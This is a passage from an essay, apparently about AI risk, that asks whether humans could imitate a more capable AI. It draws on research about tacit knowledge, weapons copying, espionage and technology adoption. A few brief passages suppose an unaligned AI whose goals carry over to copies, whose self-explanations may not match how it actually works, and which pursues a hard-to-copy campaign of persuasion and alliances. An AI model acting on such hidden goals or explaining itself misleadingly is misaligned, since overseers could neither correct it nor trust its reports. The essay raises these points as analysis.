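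The age of the technology probably explains much of the difference between Japan and the laser laboratories. Japanese readers were catching up with machines that British firms had used for decades, long enough for people to work out what mattered and write manuals about it. Collins's physicists were copying a device that its makers had announced 18 months earlier. Humans trying to match a rapidly improving AI would be in a position more like the physicists'.

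### How know-how dies out

Followers can also lose skills they already have. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, anyone starting again would have to partly reinvent the weapons, because the judgement needed to use any surviving documents would be lost.

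The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of nuclear programmes, including the slow progress of states that copied an existing weapon, and on interviews with American designers, who insisted that their computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that the United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast. They did not claim that all the knowledge would be lost, since textbook physics would remain, and they could not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts would quickly succeed in building a bomb. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

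Automation could erode ordinary skills in the same way without anyone intending it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Novices do routine work for low pay and the chance to observe the experts they work with. Once they become experts, their skill matches the best expert they met or their own best idea, whichever is better. When a machine does the routine work instead, a novice loses that chance to learn.

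Today's experts gain from cheaper routine work, while later generations bear most of the loss, so firms automate more than is good for society. With moderate automation, growth slows. With enough of it, tacit knowledge gradually disappears and growth stops. Ide gives the fall in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points, as

Δ*g* = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* · *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

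Here *g* is the growth rate before automation, which Ide sets at 2%, and *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. The share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, *x*, is 65%. Each career stage lasts *T* = 20 years, and θ, a measure of how widely experts differ in skill, is 0.5. With these values, automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. If the 30% case also brings a one-off productivity gain of 7%, slower growth cancels the gain within 20 years and leaves output about 14% lower by 2100 than it would have been without AI.

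Ide offers these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and they leave out any help that AI gives to innovation. They also depend on the assumption that novices learn existing skills only by working beside experts. When Ide adds AI assistants that experts can consult, the assistants make up for some of the missing skill but also give novices less reason to acquire it. Such people could stay productive as long as the assistants worked, but they would be less able to copy a more capable AI on their own, because fewer of them would have the skill to judge or repair what they copied.

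### A file that nobody can read

Ide notes that AI, unlike earlier automation, can acquire and use knowledge that nobody has managed to codify. It learns this knowledge from examples. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until the model performs well. Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do, but nobody can read the parameters as a set of instructions.

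An AI model's parameters fit awkwardly into the usual distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information or instructions in words or symbols, which can therefore be stored and copied by impersonal means such as computer files. Parameters are symbols in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly, but a person who looks at them learns nothing. A model's skills can therefore be passed on without anyone being able to explain them, which is usually impossible with human skills.

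The parameters of a closed model are secret from outsiders, but even the developer cannot describe what they contain. Some of it may be like the laser builders' unrecognised knowledge, which better science could make explicit, and some may never be describable. Collins leaves the same question open for human abilities such as language. In practice the parameter file works as a turnkey package, since it lets people use a skill that none of them has.

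Keith Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* describes a further kind, collective tacit knowledge, which Collins locates in society rather than in individuals. Collins used it to explain why people can act on their reading of a social situation and machines cannot. Language models have since learned a good deal of this knowledge from text, so the strong version of his claim now looks wrong. A copied file will still go out of date as social practices change.

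A follower with the file and enough hardware avoids nearly everything that held up the laser laboratories. But the file doesn't show how the leader trained the model or how to train a better one. That knowledge is in the leader's code, data and staff, and some of it is ordinary human tacit knowledge. A follower with only the file may end up like the Chinese plants that received only machinery, whose advantage faded as the equipment aged. This would not apply to a model good enough at AI research to develop its own successor, because copying it would also give the follower some of the research ability of the leader's staff.

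Copying the file also copies whatever goals the model has, so a copy of an unaligned AI is also unaligned. This is a serious problem for Christiano's assumption. Further training might change the copy's goals, but as long as nobody can interpret the parameters, it is hard to check whether the training has worked or to extract the skill without the goals.

A follower without the file has to learn from what the model does and says. It may be able to ask for endless demonstrations, which no laser builder would have had time to give, and another AI can learn from them much as an apprentice does. People can learn something too, as some have by studying the games of superhuman programs. But a model's explanation of its own answer may not match the process that produced it, so asking it how it works is less reliable than it seems. The physicists from Glasgow and Moscow needed three separate weeks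 together even though, as Collins found, they already shared the same broad "language of science". Humans might not have that advantage with a far more capable AI.

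## Complex systems: why having the design is not enough

The TEA laser was simple enough that its builders could see whether it worked and change one thing at a time until it did. A fighter aircraft or a large company combines thousands of choices, many of which work only alongside others. A follower that knows nearly all of these choices can still fail and not find out which of the others it got wrong.

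### Profits that nobody competes away

Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, showed that copying by newcomers need not eliminate the extra profit of an industry's most profitable firm, even when anyone can enter and no firm has market power or benefits from being large. They built causal ambiguity into a model of competition, in which a new firm can't know how efficient it will be until it has paid to find out, however much it studies the existing firms.

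Suppose a plant costs $10 million to build. One plant in five works well and earns $40 million over its life, while the other four earn nothing and close. Everyone can see that the owner of a good plant gets back four times what it spent. But a newcomer would spend $10 million for a one-in-five chance of $40 million, worth $8 million on average, so it stays out. The successful firm keeps its profits without a patent or a secret. New firms would enter only if a good plant earned more than $50 million.

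Lippman and Rumelt wrote for economists, but their article had little effect on economics and instead became a foundation of research on business strategy (Klein, 2012, *Why Do Firms Differ?*). Lippman and Rumelt took the uncertainty as given, but a later model offers one explanation for it.

### Rivkin's landscape

In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) asked whether complexity alone could protect a successful strategy. His model leaves out the usual obstacles, such as scarce resources and retaliation by the leader, so a follower can fail only because the strategy is hard to find or copy.

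A strategy in the model consists of *N* yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to own shops or whether to offer credit. Each decision's contribution to the firm's performance depends on that decision and on *K* others. A computer draws the contributions at random, one for every combination of the decisions involved, and the firm's performance is the average of its *N* contributions.

One can picture the possible strategies as points in a landscape, where height is performance and neighbouring points differ in one decision. A local peak is a strategy that no single change can improve, although a very different strategy may be much better.

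When *K* is zero, the landscape has one peak. A firm can reach it by testing each decision separately and keeping whatever works better. At the other extreme, every decision affects every contribution, so changing one decision gives a performance unrelated to the previous one. A strategy is a local peak if its performance is the highest of *N* + 1 random values, its own and those of its *N* neighbours, and the probability of that is 1/(*N* + 1). With 20 decisions there are 1,048,576 strategies and about 50,000 local peaks. A firm that improves one step at a time will stop at one of them, probably not the highest.

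Rivkin showed that finding the best strategy is NP-complete once decisions interact enough, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of decisions. Firms therefore have to use rules of thumb or learn from the leader. In his simulations, both approaches worked less well as interactions increased. Firms that improved step by step soon got stuck with poor strategies that no small change could improve, and firms that tried to copy a high performer lost a great deal of performance through small errors.

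Such interactions can be deadly in engineering. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) recounts how engineers at Skunk Works, the advanced-projects division of the American aircraft maker Lockheed, added radar-absorbing material to the U-2 spy plane. The material spoiled the plane's aerodynamics, and the first test destroyed an aircraft and killed its pilot.

### What a copy that is 95% right is worth

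Suppose a follower copies each decision correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of copying a strategy of 20 decisions without error, and a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of doing so for a strategy of 100. To have an even chance of copying all 100, it would need to copy each one correctly with probability 0.993.

These figures are too pessimistic if an imperfect copy is still worth something. In Rivkin's model, a contribution keeps the leader's value only if the follower has copied that decision and the *K* decisions it depends on, which happens with probability 0.95^(*K* + 1). The other contributions fall back, on average, to about what a random strategy would earn. The copy therefore keeps roughly this share of the leader's advantage over a random strategy:

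share kept ≈ 0.95^(*K* + 1)

If the decisions are independent, the follower keeps 95% of the advantage. If each depends on four others, it keeps 77%, and if each depends on nine others, 60%. The share falls to 36% only when each depends on 19 others. The number of decisions matters only because it limits how many others each one can depend on, so a follower keeps more of the advantage when copying 100 independent decisions than when copying 20 that all affect each other.

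The arithmetic also leaves out feedback. A follower that copies 100 decisions will get about five wrong, but it can test the result and correct its mistakes. If the decisions are independent, it needs at most 100 tests to find the errors. If the copy improves only when all five errors are fixed together, there are about 75 million sets of five decisions to try. Most real systems fall between these extremes, and engineers can often work out where to look. Quick tests also help. A laser builder could try again the next day, whereas someone copying a plan to win an election might have to wait years.

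A follower that copies only part of a system can end up worse off than before, because the new practices clash with those it has kept. The simulation study *How Much to Copy?* points out that research on firms still tends to assume that imitating high performers helps the imitator.

The leader faces some of the same difficulty when it tries to repeat its own success, for instance by opening a second factory. In a later paper, *Reproducing Knowledge*, Rivkin found that simple strategies are easy for both leader and rival to reproduce, and very complex ones are hard for both. The leader's advantage is greatest at moderate complexity, as long as it knows more than the rival about why the original worked. An AI's advantage could be greater still, since it can run exact copies of itself.

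The model suggests that how easily humans could copy an AI depends on the kind of strategy it uses. Buying shares in a promising company is nearly a single decision, and humans who see the AI do it can buy shares too. This resembles Christiano's example of making money, where his assumption is most plausible. A campaign of investments, alliances and persuasion, each timed to support the others, would be much harder to copy, even if humans could see 95% of it.

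### Battleships and stealth fighters

Weapons are the best-known test of whether complexity prevents copying. International relations scholars have often assumed that a rising power has what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness. It can save the cost of research, avoid projects that turn out to be impossible, and spend the savings on improving the leader's design. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that this advantage has largely disappeared for the most advanced weapons because they have become so complex.

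A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. The number of possible conflicts between parts rises even faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 form about 45 billion. In most pairs the two parts never affect each other, but the designers have to find the pairs in which they do.

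The Gillis argue that an imitator gains an advantage only if it can readily acquire the skills and facilities to use foreign knowledge, and if that knowledge spreads quickly. They believe both conditions held before the First World War and neither holds now. Carmakers could once switch to making aircraft, and Rolls-Royce was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to produce them. Makers of military engines now use machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. Much of the knowledge has also become tacit and is divided among thousands of people.

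They test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain's Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three earlier ones. In 2005 the United States brought into service the F-22, a stealth fighter that is very hard to detect by radar. China developed the J-20 in response.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 88% from 1890 to 1916 | 3,092% from 1991 to 2017 |
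| Military spending | Doubled from 1890 to 1916 | Rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017 |
| Access to foreign technology | Limited, and the navy ignored some of what it had | Stolen designs, purchased engines, foreign advisers and the wreck of a stealth aircraft |
| Time to produce an answer | Three to five years | About 20 years |
| Quality, as the Gillis judge it | Equal or superior to British ships | Inferior to the F-22 |

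Germany succeeded despite its own navy. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz opposed more capable battleships because their cost might break up the political coalition that supported his fleet. He obstructed research on turbines, and the navy disregarded intelligence about the new British design. Yet by 1910–11, German companies were producing modern turbines, and 6-inch armour from the steelmaker Krupp gave about as much protection as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British shells.

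China had far more help but struggled. Its J-20 fighter was easier for radar to detect from the side and rear than an American stealth fighter, and the small wings near its nose made it easier to detect from the front too. Between 2010 and 2015, China spent some $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. One exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers still didn't know the main cause. China also had trouble with an older Russian fighter that it had already built under licence. At one point the Chinese engines in its version reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the originals.

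### How much the comparison proves

The difference in copying times is less striking if, like Mansfield, one measures them as a share of the leader's own development time. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from the start of the programme to entry into service, so China needed about 100% of the leader's time. Britain had designed and built the *Dreadnought* in about two years, so Germany's three to five years were well over 100%. But the follower's delay still grew, from a few years to the twelve between the two fighters' entry into service, and the later copy was worse.

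The cost figures are weaker evidence. The Gillis say China saves 14 to 20% on each aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. These are also prices per aircraft, so they are little help in estimating what each country spent on development.

The two followers also started from different positions. Germany's steel and chemical industries were among the best in the world, while China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet designs of combat aircraft on its own. The size of the initial gap may therefore explain some of the difference between the two cases. Japan is a useful check because by the 1980s it was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16 was no better than the latest F-16 and cost at least twice as much to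 produce, according to the political scientist Stephen Brooks, quoted by the Gillis.

Even the original maker can struggle to repeat its work. The United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, and a study six years later estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft. Much of that would presumably go on tools and suppliers. Lost knowledge was clearly the problem with Fogbank, the codename for a material in American nuclear warheads. When officials needed more, they found few records of how their predecessors had made it in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

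### What stolen files leave out

Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. In an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli agreed that having such designs is much better than not having them, but he listed several reasons why they are not enough. The designs may be out of date or omit details that the makers took for granted. Some instructions may look wrong to anyone who doesn't know the reason for them. The files may also leave out how to make a material or how to fit the parts together.

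Small omissions matter because tolerances are tight. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. Mauro Gilli's other examples include impurities in turbine blades, a slightly different rubber in a seal, and too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. A perfect part can also corrode because of the metal next to it, so an exact printed copy of an American component may fail in a Chinese aircraft.

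Having the object itself helps a follower less than it once did. China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999 and could measure its shape. But this shape flies so badly that Kelly Johnson, a celebrated Lockheed designer, thought the aircraft would never get off the ground. It can fly only because software constantly adjusts the controls. That software drew on more than 20 years of work by dozens of people, and a follower can't work out how to make the aircraft fly by looking at the wreck.

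Recruiting a defector would not supply the missing knowledge either. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so any one of them knows only a small part of the aircraft.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could complement human intuition in developing complex systems but not replace it. AI systems have since become able to write and test large programs on their own, so a follower can now find software faults much faster. But it still has to run jet engines until they fail and learn to cast better turbine blades, and computing alone can't do either.

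### The replies, and the record since 2019

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with the Gillis in the same journal, *International Security*. Horowitz's earlier work was among the article's targets. According to Gilli and Gilli, he had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that weapons could become more "lootable" as they draw on commercial products. The Gillis answer that many crucial military technologies, such as stealth, have no commercial use, and that the equipment and skills behind them don't transfer from civilian industry.

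Some skills take a long time to acquire, however much a government wants them. The objection heard most often was that a country with enough political will can find a way, but Mauro Gilli told Gady that China's engine programme, under way since the 1980s, showed otherwise.

A follower that wants to keep a stronger opponent away has more options than one that wants the opponent's capabilities for itself, and it might not need a copy. A long-range anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars or less, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. When Gady raised this point, Mauro Gilli called it a valid objection but replied that China was also buying carriers, fighters and submarines, which would be wasteful if missiles were enough. In The Diplomat, the Gillis also accept that electronic warfare and careful planning can partly make up for poorer stealth, and that in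 1999 Serbia found tactics that reduced its technological disadvantage.

Since 2019 China has produced a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and shown a newer combat aircraft. Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, argues that neither Russia nor China matches American stealth. In an undated EurAsian Times article, *"Clear Copy" Of F-35! U.S. Air Force Boss Speaks On China's J-35A*, the analyst Collin Koh warns that outsiders can't be certain how well the J-35 performs and advises against dismissing it. The Gillis predicted that catching up would be slow and expensive, not that China would fail. Nobody has published a test that would settle the question, so their prediction has been neither refuted nor confirmed.

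An inferior copy may be enough for some purposes. In *China's Copycat Fighter*, Wong considers the J-35 worse than the F-35 but good enough to win export orders. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* argues that the newer aircraft could be valuable for coordinating other weapons even if American fighters are better.

China may be copying the wrong part of American stealth, according to a US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). The analysts say China attributes American success with stealth to advanced technology, while they attribute it to the way the United States combines stealth with the rest of its air operations. If the analysts are right, this is an example of causal ambiguity, and China could build a perfect copy of the F-35 without gaining the advantage it wanted.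 However, the US Air Force is China's rival, not a neutral judge, and it may be mistaken about the sources of its own success.

### When theft worked

Some copies of complex weapons have succeeded. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept three that were intact, and in 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy. Engineers under the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev took one bomber apart and measured its components. Their version, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and in 1951 a Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test.

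Even this copy required much original engineering. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that didn't match the American sheets, so the engineers had to rework many parts to keep the weight down without losing strength. They also used a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one. They could make these changes because the Soviet aircraft industry had years of experience and they had complete, working aircraft to compare with their own. Meanwhile, the United States had moved on to the B-47, a much faster jet bomber that first flew seven months after the Tu-4.

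Soviet spies went on collecting designs for decades. In 1985, the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology could shorten a Soviet weapons project by up to two years if the project was well advanced, and by up to five if it was at an early stage (cited in Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019, *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*). In the early 1980s, more than 5,000 projects a year benefited, yet Soviet weapons makers were falling further behind.

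Cheung and his co-authors also say that foreign technology, and China's growing ability to absorb it, contributed most to reviving the country's defence industry. This is compatible with the Gillis' findings, because copying can greatly improve a country's performance and still leave it behind the leader.

### Measuring what the Stasi's spies were worth

Case studies can't establish how much espionage contributes on average. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) had unusually good evidence because a database kept by the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It records 189,725 pieces of information that informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords.

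They used the keywords to match each item to one or more of 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that received more information, relative to their output, later caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output produced from given amounts of labour and capital. Stolen information narrowed the gap, and they estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

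In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimated that West German productivity was 189% higher than East German productivity in 1989, so East Germany had reached about 35% of the Western level. Without spying, that ratio would have been 13.3% lower, or about 30%. Two decades of very successful spying therefore raised it by about five percentage points and left most of the gap in place. The earlier version also included a smaller estimate, in which the ratio would have been about 6% lower without spying, so we can be more confident that spying helped than about how much it helped.

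The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson tested whether spying caused the gains. They looked separately at information from informants active since 1970, before the Stasi could know how industries would develop later, and at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. The estimated benefits were at least as large. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which received none of the information, and found no similar effect.

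Most of the stolen material was probably worthless. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. Oddly, items rated "low value" also seemed to help, while those rated "valuable" did not.

### Getting information and being able to use it

The benefit of espionage depended on how far behind an industry was. Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap with West Germany. A given amount of information narrowed the gap three times as much in the group with the smallest gap as in the next group, and about six times as much as in the third. They found no statistically significant effect in the group furthest behind. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries could make better use of the information.

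The Soviet navy had the same problem with its submarines. A spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker helped it learn how the United States made very quiet propellers. But as Gilli and Gilli recount, making such propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could produce.

Humans who can read a more capable AI's records may be in a similar position. If they are as far behind as East Germany's weakest industries were, the records may help them little, although they could still run a copied model file.

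Electronics, the industry that Stasi informants reported on most, shows how fast the leader can move in the meantime. West German productivity in electronics was 376% above East Germany's in 1972 and 416% above it in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the gap would have reached 562% without espionage, so the spying slowed its growth but did not stop it.

Spying also reduced East Germany's own research. An industry that received one standard deviation more information applied for about 0.16 fewer patents per million euros of output over the following three years, a drop equal to roughly half the East German average. This estimate is less precise than the one for productivity, and patents are an imperfect measure of research. But the historian Kristie Macrakis had reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. Gudrais's *The Seductions of Snooping* reports her view that the spying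 was mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West and that East Germany should have invested in innovation. Meyersson, quoted by the website OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

After German reunification in 1990, East German firms lost their main source of new technology and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of experience doing their own research. Glitz and Meyersson leave open how much this contributed to the region's poor economic performance afterwards.

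## The skills a follower needs before it can copy

Stolen information brought no measurable benefit to the East German industries furthest behind the West, perhaps because their engineers couldn't use it. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows.

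Their argument starts with how individuals learn. People remember new things by linking them to concepts they already have, so someone who knows a subject well learns more from the next lesson. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners, partly because they already understood various programming concepts.

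A firm also has to pass knowledge among its employees. Some firms rely on a "gatekeeper", an employee who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues. But the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation, so one brilliant gatekeeper can't make up for a staff that knows little about the field.

### Research has two products

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that research produces both new information and the ability to use other people's. Economists had usually considered only the first. The second would explain why some firms pay for basic research even though most of the findings become public. The work keeps their scientists familiar enough with the field to respond quickly when a competitor makes a major advance.

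Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, express the core of the model in symbols. With slightly different notation, a firm's useful new knowledge *k* is

*k* = *x* + β · γ(*x*, *d*) · *X*

Here *x* is the firm's own research and *X* is the research its rivals do. The firm can use a share γ of its rivals' research, and this share rises with *x* and falls with *d*, the difficulty of learning from others. Each unit of rival research the firm can use is worth β units of its own, where β is between zero and one. The original model also includes research by universities and government laboratories, which the firm has to absorb in the same way.

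For example, suppose γ is *x*/(*x* + *d*), β is one, and the rivals do 100 units of research while the firm does 20.

| Difficulty *d* | Rival research the firm can use | Extra rival research it could use if it did one more unit of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 units | 0.77 |
| 20 | 50 units | 1.22 |
| 80 | 20 units | 0.79 |
| 500 | 4 units | 0.18 |

With this formula, a firm that does no research can use none of its rivals' work, even if it is easy to learn from. A firm's own research helps it learn most when learning is moderately difficult. When learning is easy, a firm that does some research can already use most of what its rivals know, and when learning is nearly impossible, a little more research hardly helps. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that greater difficulty always makes a firm's own research more useful for learning. Leahy and Neary argue that this is implausible when learning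 is extremely difficult. If they are right, studying harder might not help humans much with AI methods that are almost incomprehensible to them.

Leahy and Neary also criticise the model because the share of rivals' research that a firm can absorb doesn't depend on how much research the rivals do. If the rivals did 100 times as much, a firm with the same staff could use 100 times as much of it. They discuss an alternative formula by Kamien and Zang. At medium difficulty, the rival research a firm can use is proportional to √(*xX*), where *x* is the firm's own research and *X* is its rivals'. If the rivals do 100 times as much research, the firm can use only ten times as much as before, so the share it can use falls to a tenth of what it was. This seems more realistic for a contest with an AI that makes discoveries much faster than humans can read about them. Cohen and Levinthal themselves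 note that a faster-moving field requires a larger staff to keep up.

### What the research figures show

Cohen and Levinthal tested their argument by combining answers from the Yale survey with research spending figures for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. If research builds the ability to learn, firms should do more research where there is a lot to learn and the learning is hard. Cohen and Levinthal expected basic science to be harder to use than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs.

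Managers had rated the relevance of various sciences to their industry on a seven-point scale. Firms spent about 0.19% of sales more on research for each additional point given to a basic science, and 0.08% of sales less for each additional point given to an applied science. Computer science is an applied field, but its results looked more like those of a basic one. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that it was advancing so quickly that firms had to do more research just to follow it.

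They also found that chemical and electrical equipment firms did more research where knowledge leaked to rivals more easily. The usual theory predicts the opposite, because leaks reduce the reward for innovation. But this result was not quite statistically significant under one of their methods. Their data also measure spending rather than learning, and where basic science matters, firms may spend more because it offers more opportunities for invention.

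Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, looked at productivity instead, using data on industries in twelve member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. An equation of the following kind can separate the two effects of research:

productivity growth = *a* + ρ*R* + δ*G* + λ*RG*

*R* is an industry's research spending relative to its output, and *G* is how far its productivity is behind the leading country's. The first term, *a*, stands for everything else. ρ is the contribution of research to innovation, δ is the catching up that would happen without research, and λ shows whether research makes an industry catch up faster. For an industry at the frontier, *G* is zero, so research can help only through innovation.

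Griffith and colleagues found that research contributed substantially to both innovation and catching up. Workers' education and skills also mattered a great deal, while trade had only a small effect. A follower that does no research therefore gives up its own inventions and some of its ability to copy. It can still gain from catching up that doesn't depend on research, for instance by buying better machines, so the prediction that it learns nothing is too strong.

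In the equation, research helps an industry catch up more when the gap is larger. The East German results suggest that this stops being true once the gap is large enough. Both findings could be right if most industries in the OECD countries were close enough to the frontier for their firms to understand what the leaders were doing.

### Falling too far behind to learn

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". As the firm loses absorptive capacity, its staff stop recognising signs that a technology is becoming important, so its managers see no reason to invest. If they later change their minds, they have to pay more to reach the same level, because they have less knowledge to build on.

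More outside knowledge may not help a follower that lacks the skills to use it. Cohen and Levinthal argue that when there is more to learn from others, firms have a reason to do more research themselves. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, add that this incentive may disappear if absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, is low enough. The follower then gains little from new discoveries elsewhere and falls further behind as they accumulate.

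Relying on copying may also weaken a follower's ability to copy. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about lockout, the apparent drop in East Germany's own research would have made its industries worse at using what the spies sent next.

### Simple practices that nobody copied

Firms also fail to copy things that require little technical skill. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) follows up a randomised experiment that economists began in 2008 with 17 weaving firms around Mumbai. The experiment covered 38 management practices, most of them routine, such as labelling yarn, servicing looms before they broke down and reviewing defects every day. Factories in Europe, Japan and the United States had used many of them for decades.

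An international consulting firm spent a month in each of 20 plants and gave the managers a detailed analysis of what they were doing wrong. In 14 of the plants, chosen at random, the consultants then spent four more months helping managers adopt better practices. The share of these practices in use there rose from 26% to 63%, compared with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the six plants that received only the analysis.

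The practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. For example, reviewing defects daily let workers repair a faulty loom the next day, when previously it might have spoiled cloth for weeks. Within three years the firms that had received help had opened more plants. Each firm spent less than $3,000 on the new practices, but got the consulting for free, which would normally have cost about $250,000.

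Every two months, the consultants listed the practices each plant still wasn't using and recorded why. At the start, managers had never heard of about 15% of the practices. Roughly three times as many were unused because the owner wrongly thought they wouldn't be profitable. Many owners believed their quality was too good to need checking, but it was good only compared with other local plants. Nearly all the plants already recorded defects, but fewer than a third of them looked at the records every day.

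Owners who simply didn't know about a practice were easy to inform, but mistaken beliefs lasted longer, and the consultants often had to try a practice on a few machines before an owner would accept it. Even once convinced, many owners took months to act, partly because they already worked an average of 68 hours a week. Lack of money for the changes themselves didn't seem to hold them back, since many of these firms were buying new machines or building factories at the time.

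The consultants decided which beliefs were mistaken and also collected most of the performance data, so they were partly judging their own work. The economists tried to limit this by visiting the factories about every two months and checking the figures with the owners. The sample was small, but the plants supplied weekly data, and quality improved enough to stand out.

When Bloom and colleagues went back nine years after the experiment, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the plants that had received only the analysis. The firms most often blamed the losses on managers leaving and directors not having enough time. Many practices had spread to other plants with the same owner, but few had spread from one firm to another. Owners could copy practices between their own plants because they had seen the results and could send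 their managers to explain.

### Workers who had reason to keep quiet

Sialkot, in Pakistan, makes about 30 million footballs a year. Workers cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather with a die, a shaped metal blade that they push through the sheet with a press. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a die that wastes less material by fitting the pentagons more tightly together. It cut total costs by about 1%, in an industry with average profit margins of 8%.

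In May 2012 they gave the $300 die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected them to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. But a large firm that hadn't been given one had bought 40 of the dies, so the die worked.

The firms that hadn't adopted the new die most often blamed resistance from their employees. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning. The owner would keep the savings on material while the cutters earned less. Some cutters therefore told owners the die was no good. The large firm with 40 dies paid its workers a fixed salary and a bonus instead.

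Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded all the owners about its benefits. In 15 firms, they also explained the conflict over pay and offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings each, $150 and $120, if the workers could show the owner they knew how to use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Over the next six months, five of the 13 that received the offer adopted the die, and none of the other 13 did.

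A typical firm would save about $413 a month with the die, enough to cover both payments in three weeks. Owners could have made the same offer themselves, but either they had not thought of it or they believed changing how they paid people was not worth the trouble. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few firms, but the effect remained statistically significant in tests designed for small samples.

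Lack of skill doesn't seem to have kept the football makers from adopting the technology. J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, reports in its summary *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* that adoption was not related to the ability of employees or managers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

The Pakistani result also casts some doubt on the explanation for the Indian one. Some Indian owners may have held mistaken beliefs because someone in the factory had a reason not to correct them. Atkin and colleagues suggest that such conflicts of interest could explain some of the lack of information in India, though the consultants' records can't show whether they did. If they did, giving owners more information would help less than changing who benefits from it.

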